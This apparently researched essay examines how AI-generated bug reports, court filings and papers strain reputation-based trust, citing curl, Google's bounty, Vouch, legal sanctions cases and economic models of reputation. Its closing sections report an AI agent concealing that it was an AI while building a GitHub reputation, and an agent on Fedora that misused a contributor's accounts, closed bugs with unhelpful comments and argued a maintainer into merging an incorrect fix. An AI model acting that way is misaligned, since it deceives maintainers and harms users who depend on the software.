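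Anthropic's scanner earned a good reputation with curl's maintainers in September, but that reputation was a poor guide to its next batch. On 5 November, the scanner sent an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%, which was below the year's average for reports of all kinds. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner because curl had raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities by then. Still, a maintainer who accepted the whole batch because the September report was excellent would have been wrong about 40 of the 45.

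In the end, curl looked for more people to check reports. Since 26 October, it has asked reporters to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them and review the fixes. Only more serious ones go privately through HackerOne. The team had quickly judged more than 90% of recent submissions to be less serious than that. Stenberg accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work.

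### Why Google saw something different

In March 2026, while the bug reports curl received were improving, submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks. Most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. That month, Google began to require stronger proof for its open-source software bounty because some AI-generated reports made up how to trigger a flaw and others described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In October 2026, Google suspended the bounty until 2027 because most automated submissions were invalid despite the new requirement.

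Part of the difference may come from how reports are counted. Most of curl's reports were not vulnerabilities either, with only 15–16% confirmed. Stenberg called them high quality because many of the rest, about 43% of all reports in 2026, described genuine bugs. A programme that pays for vulnerabilities may put a harmless bug in the same category as a fabrication. If curl's confirmed rate stayed near its April level, about four in ten of its reports described neither a vulnerability nor any other bug.

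Counting cannot explain why curl now sees so few invented details, but money might. Google paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, and a person who sends a hundred unchecked findings can profit if one earns a reward. curl offers only credit, which is worth most to people who care about their reputation. The difference in rewards would also explain why false reports flooded Bugcrowd while the reports sent to curl improved, although the project with no bounty and a 600% increase is a counterexample.

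The two programmes also cover different software. curl is a single, thoroughly documented program, and a reporter can build it and test a claim in minutes. Google's bounty covers many projects, some of which may be harder to run, so a careless reporter has more opportunity to submit an untested claim. Nobody seems to have compared the programmes using the same definition of a valid report, which would be the first step in deciding between these explanations. If Google reopened its bounty without payments, any change in fabricated reports would help show how much payment affects them.

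### Vouch: a list of trusted contributors

For code contributions, a project can use a person's judgement instead of a score. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a tool called Vouch for this in February 2026. His own project, the terminal program Ghostty, uses it, and he took the idea from Pi, an AI coding agent whose maintainer already kept a similar list. It works as follows:

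1. The project keeps a text file of usernames. A plain entry means that a maintainer has vouched for the person, and a minus sign in front of the name means that a maintainer has denounced them.
2. A newcomer introduces themselves, for example by explaining what they would like to change. If a maintainer is satisfied, they reply with a short command, and the software adds the newcomer to the file.
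3. When somebody opens a pull request, a script looks them up. It lets vouched people through and blocks denounced ones. If the project requires vouching, it also blocks everyone who is not on the list.
4. If the project wishes, the script closes blocked pull requests automatically, before anybody has read them.

A project can also import other projects' lists, so that a person who has earned trust in one place can start work in another.

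Vouching is easier on newcomers than a Signal threshold, because they need one maintainer's approval and no record. The maintainer also spends a minute reading an introduction before anyone spends hours on code. But a model can tailor a short introduction as easily as a proposal on Freelancer.com. Vouching for a person also covers code they have not yet written, so an attacker can earn a maintainer's trust and then abuse it, as the person who put a backdoor into the compression tool xz did.

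Shared lists save further work but also spread mistakes. Suppose ten projects each have a 2% chance of vouching for a particular bad contributor, and their decisions are independent. If each relies on its own list, the contributor will get into 0.2 projects on average. If all ten accept anyone vouched for by any of the others, a single mistake lets the contributor into all ten. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%, so the average rises to 1.8 projects.

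The same happens with denunciations. Suppose each of ten projects has a 1% chance of denouncing a good contributor over a misunderstanding. If the projects keep separate lists, a contributor denounced by one can still work on the other nine. If they all import each other's denunciations, the contributor has a nearly 10% chance of being excluded from all of them. The contributor may also find it hard to appeal to projects that copied the entry and know nothing about the incident.

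Copied entries can also look like independent agreement. A maintainer who sees the same name denounced on ten lists may take this as strong evidence, though nine of the entries may be copies of the first, which by Goldman's reasoning add no evidence. A safer rule would admit a person only if two projects had vouched for them after separate examinations. In the example, this would reduce the chance of wrongly admitting the bad contributor to 1.6%, but projects could apply the rule only if the lists recorded which decisions were original.

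curl would gain little from such a list for code. Stenberg reports that the flood has affected only its vulnerability reports, not its ordinary issues or pull requests. The stakes are different as well. If a script closes a good pull request, the project loses an improvement, and its author can try elsewhere. If a gate turns away a real vulnerability report, users remain exposed to a flaw that somebody already knows how to find.

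### Can strangers still help?

Valsorda, the former head of security for the Go language, argued in June 2026 that this danger has become smaller. Models can now find vulnerabilities, so the scarce work is triage, which means deciding which findings are real and serious. An outsider the maintainers have no reason to trust cannot help with that, because even if the outsider has spent a day weeding out false findings, the maintainers don't know how carefully it was done and have to repeat the work. Valsorda therefore rates such reports no higher than a model's raw output.

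Some of curl's experience supports him. Curl had asked to join the scanning programme before Anthropic sent its 45 findings, and Stenberg thought other people would otherwise have found the same flaws and reported them separately. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. If many people can find a flaw with ordinary tools, a project loses little by turning one of them away.

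But a project's own scans do not find everything. By May 2026, curl's use of several AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year. Outsiders kept reporting real vulnerabilities, and by mid-November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026. People use different models and instructions, and some are more patient than others, while maintainers have limited time to try every approach themselves.

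Strangers can also do part of the triage in a way that doesn't depend on trust. Stenberg advises reporters to start with a short explanation in their own words, include a program that triggers the flaw and propose a fix. Maintainers can run the program without trusting the reporter, and even an imperfect fix saves them time. Valsorda's argument applies most strongly to strangers who only say they have checked their work.

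A rule like the one at Node.js would exclude useful people. According to Stenberg, most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never submitted anything to it before, many of them under pseudonyms. Only some of them will have a good Signal from other projects. Suppose 60% of curl's reports came from people without a score and were as likely to be valid as the rest. In mid-2025, with two reports a week and 5% of them valid, closing the form to these people would have diverted about one real vulnerability every four months. In April 2026, with a report every 20 hours and 15% of them valid, it would have diverted about three a month.

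The loss from excluding newcomers can thus grow more than tenfold in a year solely because tools improve. Node.js closed its form to newcomers in February 2026, just before curl's reports improved. A project with such a rule could find out what it is now losing by reviewing a random sample of newcomers' reports each month and comparing the share confirmed with the share for reporters who pass the threshold.

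## Court filings: the lawyer's signature as a guarantee

Judges have to decide the cases that people bring, so a court can't refuse new work for a month, as curl did, or turn away people without a track record, as Node.js does. Few judges have time to research every point of law themselves. In the United States and England, much of a legal argument consists of claims about what earlier courts decided. Lawyers find those decisions and explain why they matter, and the judge usually starts from their account. A judge can look up one cited case in minutes, but a busy judge will not look up all of them, and the lawyer's signature is supposed to make checking every case unnecessary.

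### What a lawyer puts at risk

In most US states, a person who wants a licence to represent others in court must earn a law degree, pass the bar exam and pass a character review. The authorities that grant the licence can take it away. Lawyers owe the court a duty of candour. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, on which most states base their own rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. They must also disclose binding decisions that go against their client if the other side has not.

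Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an attorney who presents a paper to a court certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments. The attorney certifies this to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) noted in a sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm*. This requirement is close to Hardwig's condition for relying on an expert, which is that the expert has conducted the inquiry necessary to know. A judge has the lawyer's signed statement that the inquiry took place, while a journal editor has to assume that the author made one. Rule 11 doesn't stop a lawyer from signing an AI-generated draft, as long as the lawyer has made the inquiry.

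If the statement proves false, the judge can make the lawyer pay the other side's costs, disregard the document, or impose another penalty strong enough to deter the lawyer and others like them. The judge can also report the lawyer to the licensing authority. Minnesota District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board* (2025) did both. The opposing party usually pays its own lawyers to look for mistakes, which nobody does at a journal or a software project.

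A lawyer who loses a licence can't get another under a new name, whereas the people Stenberg banned from reporting bugs to curl could open a new account the next day. Because a licence is expensive and belongs to one identifiable person, a judge can give a lawyer's first brief much the same hearing as a veteran's. This spares honest new lawyers the poor treatment that Friedman and Resnick found unavoidable for newcomers when people can change names freely.

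### Established firms and invented cases

In *Lacey*, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented a plaintiff in a dispute with the insurer State Farm. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case. He had to decide whether State Farm could keep some internal documents confidential. On 14 April 2025, he received a ten-page brief from the two firms with 27 legal citations. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

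Wilner was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked them up. He could not find a long quotation in the decision it supposedly came from, and could not find another decision at all. He asked the lawyers to check both. Two hours later they sent a new version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others that AI had produced. The covering email described the two references as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI.

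Wilner then demanded sworn statements and ordered a senior lawyer to check every citation. A lawyer at Ellis George had used AI tools to write an outline, and colleagues at K&L Gates had put research from the outline into the brief. Nobody at either firm had checked that research. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that the outline came from AI, and had not asked.

The firms' standing does not seem to have delayed the first discovery of errors, which took an afternoon. But Wilner found them because the argument interested him, not because he doubted it, and he wrote that the invented material almost ended up in a judicial order. State Farm's lawyers had no chance to catch the errors in a reply, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time. Misplaced trust between the two firms did more harm. K&L Gates relied on research from another firm's lawyer, who had relied on AI, so the chain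 of reliance did not lead back to anyone who had read the cases.

Wilner struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff's requests about the documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He accepted the individual lawyers' apologies and did not penalise them. The plaintiff owed none of the money, but she lost the dispute over the documents because of her lawyers' mistake.

A $31,100 penalty deters carelessness only if lawyers expect somebody to find the error. Suppose a lawyer would need four and a half hours to check 27 citations, at a cost of $2,700. Skipping the check then saves money on average if the chance of being caught with an error is below 2,700/31,100, or about 9%. Suppose also that one unchecked draft in five contains an invented case. If judges and opponents find half of these, the chance is 10% and checking is just worthwhile. If they trust the firm's name and find only a quarter,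 the chance falls to 5% and the firm saves money by not checking. Lawyers also risk losing their licence and clients, so they have more reason to check than this sum suggests, but their signatures still become less reliable if nobody checks the filings.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms, had AI policies, training requirements and a second level of review, which is more than the firms in *Lacey* seem to have used. On 9 April 2026 it nevertheless filed an emergency motion that contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The motion concerned the insolvency of Prince Global Holdings. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, told the judge that the people involved had ignored the AI policies and that the second review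 had missed the errors, according to Hoodline (2026).

The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the errors. According to Above the Law (2026), Dietderich learned of the problem a week after the filing and apologised to the court two days later. Nothing suggests that the name of Dietderich's firm protected the motion from its opponents, since a rival firm gains by finding such errors. It is unknown whether the judge would have found them without the opposing lawyers.

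Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) notes that the firm had asked for *ex parte* relief, which a judge can grant before hearing the other side. A judge who grants it immediately has only one side's account of the law, and the check that worked here would come too late to affect the decision.

In England, an invented case went unnoticed for much longer because outsiders could not see the document that relied on it. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a boy challenged a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to continue prosecuting him for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the dates from the High Court's judgment of 29 October 2026. A senior prosecutor recorded her reasons on 21 April, citing the nonexistent *R v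 J* three times. Six days later, a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue the prosecution. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then found the error. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a statement explaining it.

The invented case therefore went undetected inside the CPS for more than five months, then was discovered within eight days of the boy's lawyers receiving the document. Secrecy explains most of the delay. The prosecutor's superior may have been less inclined to look up the case because the prosecutor was senior, but may also have reviewed the decision without checking any case law.

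The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009, but the boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had cited did not appear there either. The two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and held that it made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and that the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. The court did not explain where the citation came from, so its judgment does not establish that AI was responsible. In July, however, the CPS had admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

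The firms in *Lacey* had similarly argued that the invented authorities were close to the real law, which Wilner called a weak defence. He was deciding how to deter careless lawyers, while the English judges were deciding whether a prosecution could continue. A court can reasonably hold that a false citation deserves punishment even if it made no difference to the case.

### What a count of discovered errors leaves out

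Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database in April 2025 of court cases involving AI-invented citations and similar errors. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

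At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. This probably exaggerates the fall, because courts take time to rule on filings and rulings take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, though subtler errors may be replacing some of the invented cases. Judges may also have become less likely to mention a problem that no longer surprises them, which would lower the count even if filings stayed the same.

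*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers and law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal account for 45% of the entries, and many people appear there without a lawyer, so people without lawyers would make up much of the list even if they were as careful as lawyers.

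Both collections also miss any error that nobody noticed, so both explanations can produce the same recorded totals. They do in the invented figures below, where each group files 10,000 documents.

| Explanation | Who filed | Filings with an invented case | Share that somebody notices | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers trust well-known firms more | Well-known firms | 100 | 20% | 20 |
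| | People without lawyers | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Readers check everyone equally | Well-known firms | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| | People without lawyers | 480 | 50% | 240 |

A researcher who sees only the recorded cases would find 12 times as many from people without lawyers as from well-known firms. If readers trust well-known firms more, the true ratio is 4 to 1, and four in five of the firms' errors have gone unnoticed. Charlotin's data therefore cannot show whether judges read prestigious filings less closely. A court could find out by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings from each group.

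Lawyers may also have more opportunity to correct an error before it enters the record. Under Rule 11, a party that wants sanctions must first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. If the opponent does so, the judge may never write about the error. But a well-known firm often faces another well-funded firm that checks its work thoroughly, so its errors could be more likely to come to light. The direction of the bias is uncertain.

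### More people are suing without a lawyer

For about two decades, roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved people without lawyers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million cases to show that the share reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022.

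Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before the growth began, which makes a local cause unlikely. The federal filing fee of $405, about double the median fee in state courts, did not prevent the increase.

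Shah and Levy also looked for AI writing in the complaints by running Pangram, the detector that the editors of *Organization Science* used, on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and has too few from people without lawyers to estimate how many of the new filers use AI. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everybody gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

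The additional cases make more work for the courts. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing. In the second quarter of 2025, cases with an unrepresented party produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that cases per court rose by about 87%. Entries per case also rose where both sides had lawyers, by 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Cases did not take noticeably longer to finish, so judges and their staff seem to have absorbed the extra work so far.

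Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, reports an almost identical increase, from 11.33% to 16.94%, but the similarity is partly a coincidence. Cohen-Sasson's figures count only plaintiffs, and the 16.94% is an average for the whole period after ChatGPT's release, while Shah and Levy's 16.8% covers a single year. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, Cohen-Sasson's measure reached 22.3%.

Cohen-Sasson also compared outcomes in two large categories of case, civil rights and "other statutory", for complaints that people wrote themselves instead of filling in a court's form. He used a score based on sentence length, typical AI vocabulary and variety of wording to identify the complaints that AI had probably helped to write. These had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others. Yet courts dismissed more of them (61.1% against 53.6%), and these cases more often ended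 before the defendant had answered. A complaint full of citations can evidently look better than it is, as can an AI-assisted preprint written in complex prose.

Shah and Levy found that the overall mix of outcomes had barely changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of the unrepresented cases that ended within 180 days before AI and 63% afterwards. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's 7.5-point gap in dismissal rates, because AI-flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases in that comparison, so the gap would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points. The gap may change, since many recent cases are still open and the ones that end early are more likely to be dismissals. It may also exist because people with weak claims are more likely to go to court now that a complaint is easier to write, rather than because AI spoiled good claims.

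Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in the AI-flagged group and 8.4% in the other, but the AI-flagged group had only 47 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Should courts trust unrepresented people less?

Some judges want more proof that a person has checked the AI's work. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) includes a rule requiring anyone who uses generative AI to draft a document to disclose it and certify that they have reviewed and verified the AI-generated text. For a lawyer, this mostly repeats Rule 11. It could still have helped in *Lacey*, because the K&L Gates lawyers would have had to ask where the outline came from before they could sign truthfully. It may be more useful to people without lawyers, who also make the Rule 11 promise when they sign but may never have heard of the rule.

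curl's experience suggests that some people will stop admitting to AI use if they expect it to count against them. A false answer is riskier in court than on a bug tracker, but a judge still has to discover it. A certificate that the filer has looked up every citation would be easier to test, because the judge can look up a few and does not need to know who or what wrote the text.

Courts can also restrict who may file. In the United States, a federal judge can require a person with a history of frivolous lawsuits to get permission before starting another, and English judges can make similar civil restraint orders. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), a US appeals court held that the judge must first warn the person, document the earlier filings, explain why they were frivolous or harassing, and keep the restriction narrow. Because these orders depend on a person's track record, they can do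 little about the recent growth. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared there before, compared with 70% of the others.

A broader policy would be to place less trust in anyone who files without a lawyer. These people have no licence to lose and usually no legal training, and they appear often in the records of invented cases. Lee's tracker opens with a quoted call for "extreme caution" when such a person cites earlier decisions. That caution is sensible if it means looking up the decisions, which does an honest person no harm. Reading the whole complaint with less care is much harder to justify. Even among the AI-flagged complaints, nearly four in ten ended in something other than dismissal, so the way a complaint is written is a poor guide to whether it deserves a hearing.

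But the law also protects people who file without a lawyer. Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, and since *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), judges have had to read their filings generously and overlook technical defects. A maintainer may ignore a stranger's report to save time for better ones, and the stranger can contribute to another project, but someone with a federal claim may have no other court to go to. Judges therefore owe some of their time to people with no reputation, even if they would find more good claims per hour by starting with the lawyers' filings. For this reason, Cohen-Sasson recommends that courts adapt through staff training and better ways of sorting cases, rather than prohibit people without lawyers from using AI.

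Caution about citations should also depend on who is likely to check them. When a person without a lawyer sues a large company, the company's lawyers have the time and databases to look up every case in the complaint, but the person may have neither to check the company's briefs. Suppose 40 in 1,000 filings by people without lawyers contain an invented case, compared with 10 in 1,000 filings by lawyers. Opposing lawyers find 80% of the invented cases, an opponent without a lawyer finds 10%, and the judge finds 30% of the rest.

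- Of the 40 bad filings by people without lawyers, 40 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 5.6 escape notice on average.
- Of the 10 bad filings by lawyers, 10 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 6.3 escape notice.

In this example, the lawyers make a quarter as many errors, but slightly more of their errors reach the judge's decision. A judge with time for a few extra checks would do well to use them on briefs that lawyers file against unrepresented opponents, and on *ex parte* motions like Sullivan & Cromwell's, which the other side has not yet answered.

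## How reputations are borrowed, bought and used up

A lawyer who signs a false statement may lose their licence. Most submitters have no licence, so recipients who trust a university, a company or an experienced bug reporter rely on the weaker threat that the submitter would lose future business or goodwill if somebody discovered that the work was poor.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future sales is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, firms promise high quality, buyers can't judge it until after they have paid, and no court enforces the promise. A firm that cheats saves money once, but then every buyer finds out and never again pays that firm for high quality. Firms still always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because they have no future profit to lose. A firm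 stays honest only if honest sales bring a continuing profit worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that this profit also repays the firm for building its reputation in the first place. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price that keeps a firm honest:

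*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀),

where *c* is the cost of high-quality work, *c*₀ the cost of the worst work that anyone can sell, and *r* the interest rate per period. If good work costs 10, the worst costs 4 and *r* is 5%, the price must be 10.30. A firm that cheats and leaves the market then makes 6.30. A firm that stays honest makes 0.30 in every period, which is also worth 6.30 today. If buyers notice the true quality only one time in ten, the extra 0.30 has to rise to 3.00. It also has to rise if AI makes bad work cheaper while good work costs as much as before.

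Few submitters charge more because of their good reputation, but it does get them better treatment, such as an earlier place in the queue, which gives them something to lose.

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know who made each product and that a cheat can't start again under a new name, but many bug reporters can. They also noted that a cheating firm will sell as much as it can before buyers notice. At 5% interest, some price can still keep firms honest as long as cheating raises output by no more than 20 times the honest amount. They called this condition "quite reasonable", which it is for a factory, but a researcher who writes one bug report a week could forward 30 a week from a model. A limit on submissions, like arXiv's, also reduces what a trusted person can gain from a burst of unchecked work.

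### When checking is worth the submitter's time

Suppose a submitter has a piece of AI output ready to send and must decide whether to check it first. Let *a* be the chance that the recipient inspects it, *e* the chance that it contains an error if nobody checks it, *L* the submitter's loss if the recipient finds an error, and *g* the cost of checking. The submitter gains by checking only if

*a* × *e* × *L* ≥ *g*.

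The table uses a loss of 100 and a checking cost of 5. The last column shows what happens if the recipient inspects a quarter of submissions.

| Chance of an error in unchecked work | Inspection rate needed to make checking pay | Faulty submissions per 100 at a 25% inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 5% | 100% | 5 |
| 2% | No rate is enough | 2 |

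If recipients stop inspecting work from people they trust, *a* falls to zero and the trusted people no longer gain anything by checking that work themselves. The trust may have been justified when the inspections stopped, but stopping them removes one of the reasons for it.

A better model can have the same effect. At a 25% inspection rate, a submitter whose model makes errors in 20% of pieces checks everything and sends no faulty work. If a new model cuts the error rate to 10%, the submitter stops checking, and 10 submissions in 100 are faulty. Even at a 2% error rate, 2 in 100 would be faulty, compared with none at 20%.

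Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable. If 2% of pieces contain errors and each check costs 5, preventing one error costs 250 on average, so checking isn't worthwhile when an error does less than 250 in total harm. A wrong page number in a reference probably does less harm than that, but a security hole in a program like curl does far more. The submitter's decision depends on *L*, which may have little to do with the harm to others.

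The example assumes that submitters care only about their own costs, that a check or an inspection finds every error, and that better models don't change the loss or the cost of checking. Some people check because they would be ashamed not to. If a submitter's check removes only some of the errors, *e* should be the reduction in the error rate, and checking becomes less attractive. A better model might make checking quicker because there is less to correct, or slower because the remaining errors are harder to see. Recipients could also raise *L* as errors become rarer. At a 2% error rate and a 25% inspection rate, *L* would have to be 1,000.

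### When many people share one name

In the example, the submitter who skips the check also bears the loss, but in an institution everyone who uses the name shares it. Suppose a faulty paper damages a laboratory's reputation by 100 units, and 50 members share the loss equally. Each loses 2 units, so a member who saves 5 by not checking comes out ahead even if the fault is certain to be discovered.

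*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published as an article in 1996) models a group's reputation as reflecting the average past behaviour of its members. Outsiders rely on that reputation because they can see only part of each member's own record. They would ignore it if they could see the whole record, and members would have no reason to protect it if nobody could see any of the record. Car buyers, for example, don't know who built their car, so they can't punish a careless worker, but the manufacturer can find and dismiss that worker. The manufacturer's reputation therefore depends on whether it can see who did what.

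In Tirole's model of a firm, some workers always take care, some never do, and the rest do so when they benefit from it. Customers pay more when they expect a higher share of good products, and the workers split the proceeds. At a firm with a good reputation, jobs are worth keeping, so the workers who respond to incentives take care and the reputation stays good. At a firm with a bad reputation, jobs are worth less, so the same kind of workers would rather risk dismissal than take care. Two firms that hire from the same pool can therefore have different reputations that are both accurate.

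Newcomers inherit the damage from a group's bad period. In a related model of corruption by Tirole, people who have cheated once have less reputation left to protect, so they keep cheating. Outsiders can't tell newcomers from old members and suspect them too, so honesty isn't worthwhile for newcomers either. One bad period can keep the group corrupt long after the culprits have left, while a brief crackdown may have no lasting effect. Tirole offered this asymmetry as an example, not a general law. To recover, a firm in this position might have to dismiss everyone, including its honest workers.

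Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, extended the model and found that a group with a strong reputation can keep it even when conditions turn unfavourable, while better conditions may not help a group with a poor one. This is mildly reassuring about well-known institutions, whose members have more to lose and so may keep checking even though AI makes it tempting to stop. An obscure institution that improves its checks may wait a long time for recipients to notice.

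Institutions differ in how much of their members' work they see:

- A law firm can require a second lawyer to review every filing and can dismiss whoever ignores the rule, although at Sullivan & Cromwell the second review missed the errors.
- The head of a small laboratory can read each paper before it goes out. If AI triples the number of papers and the head has no more time, each gets a third as much attention.
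- A university has thousands of researchers and rarely reads their papers before submission. It may learn of a problem only when somebody outside complains.

A university may also have little incentive to check its researchers' papers. Ma says that plausible but unreliable papers benefit, among others, institutions that are rewarded for the number of papers they publish. A university address may still be evidence of an author's training, but it is poor evidence that anyone there checked the paper.

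### Why acceptances can stop being evidence

A track record is useful because somebody checked the earlier work. Suppose a programmer sends a project ten changes, and the maintainers review them all and accept the eight that are sound. They now trust her and merge her next 40 changes unread. But she has started forwarding a model's output, and only half of these changes are sound. Of her 50 changes, the project has accepted 48 (96%), but only 28 (56%) were sound.

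The maintainers would have accepted those 40 changes whether or not they were sound, so the acceptances are no more evidence of quality than the support of Goldman's expert who always agrees. Another project that sees 48 acceptances on her profile cannot know this.

The maintainers could avoid the problem by counting only the changes they reviewed. If they reviewed 10 of the 40 at random, they would expect to find five sound and five faulty. Her record would fall to 13 out of 20, or 65%, and would continue to approach 50% as they reviewed more.

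Some track records mix checked and unchecked work. Researchers qualify as arXiv endorsers by posting several papers, which moderators screen but do not peer-review. A lawyer who has never been sanctioned may be careful, or may have faced opponents who didn't check the citations.

Bad work can also be discovered without an inspection, for example when a program crashes or another laboratory can't repeat a result. But this takes time, and the delay weakens the threat of exposure. In Shapiro's model, when interest rates are low, the extra profit needed to keep a firm honest grows roughly in proportion to the delay. If a faulty result takes two years to be discovered instead of a month, a good name must be worth about 24 times as much per month to keep its holder honest.

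### Lent, sold and stolen names

*Reputation laundering* is passing off unchecked or poor work as sound by attaching a trusted name to it. The simplest way is for someone trusted to put their name on work they haven't read. A court documented this in the *Lacey* case, where K&L Gates signed a brief containing research it hadn't checked. A professor who signs a student's AI-drafted paper unread does the same thing. Neither has to intend fraud, and the submission may look ordinary because the person named on it agreed to be named.

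Other people buy authorship from *paper mills*, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for researchers who need publications for their careers. Publishers were dealing with paper mills long before language models. In 2023, Hindawi, a subsidiary of the publisher Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 articles after finding signs of systematic manipulation. Buying authorship gives the researcher a publication that later editors and employers may treat as part of a track record, and it damages the journal's reputation.

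Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, predict that automated paper mills could produce in a day what current ones produce in a year. It is already well established that people buy and sell authorship. Ma doubts that better models alone will solve the problem, because a paper mill can keep using an unreliable model as long as the papers look plausible enough to publish.

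People can also use a real researcher's name without permission. Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, reported in 2025 that a journal had published an AI-generated article under his name without his involvement. In the inspection condition, *L* is close to zero for the person behind a false attribution, because the victim suffers the loss. More inspections may catch such articles but give the culprit hardly any reason to improve them.

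### Accounts that earn trust in order to use it

For more than two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes to xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, while other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long.

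Jia Tan's earlier changes were mostly good, so the record accurately described past work, but it couldn't show what someone who had built it for a single attack would do next. The threat of losing the reputation didn't help because, in terms of Klein and Leffler's condition, the attacker expected to gain more from the backdoor than the reputation was worth.

In Shapiro's model, a reputation is worth exactly what it cost to build. If that holds for software accounts, AI weakens the deterrent against misusing a trusted account, because a record of small, correct changes now takes less time and effort to build. An attacker who can build another identity in a few weeks will give one up for a much smaller return than an attacker who spent two years building theirs.

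An AI agent has already built a record of this kind. In early 2026, Socket, a software security company, investigated a GitHub account named Kai Gritun. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent behind it submitted technically correct fixes to popular projects and quickly acquired a reputation that a human developer would need months to earn. Its GitHub profile did not mention that it was an AI, and the agent revealed this only when it emailed one of Socket's engineers. Socket found nothing malicious in the account's work, so the case does not show an agent abusing the trust it gained.

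An attacker with an established account can skip even those weeks. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of the Linux distribution Fedora wrote to a contributor whose accounts an AI agent had apparently been using. According to Fedora's mailing list, the agent had assigned dozens of bugs to itself and closed others with plausible but unhelpful comments. It had also submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When the maintainer objected, the agent replied with generated arguments until he or she gave in and merged the fix.

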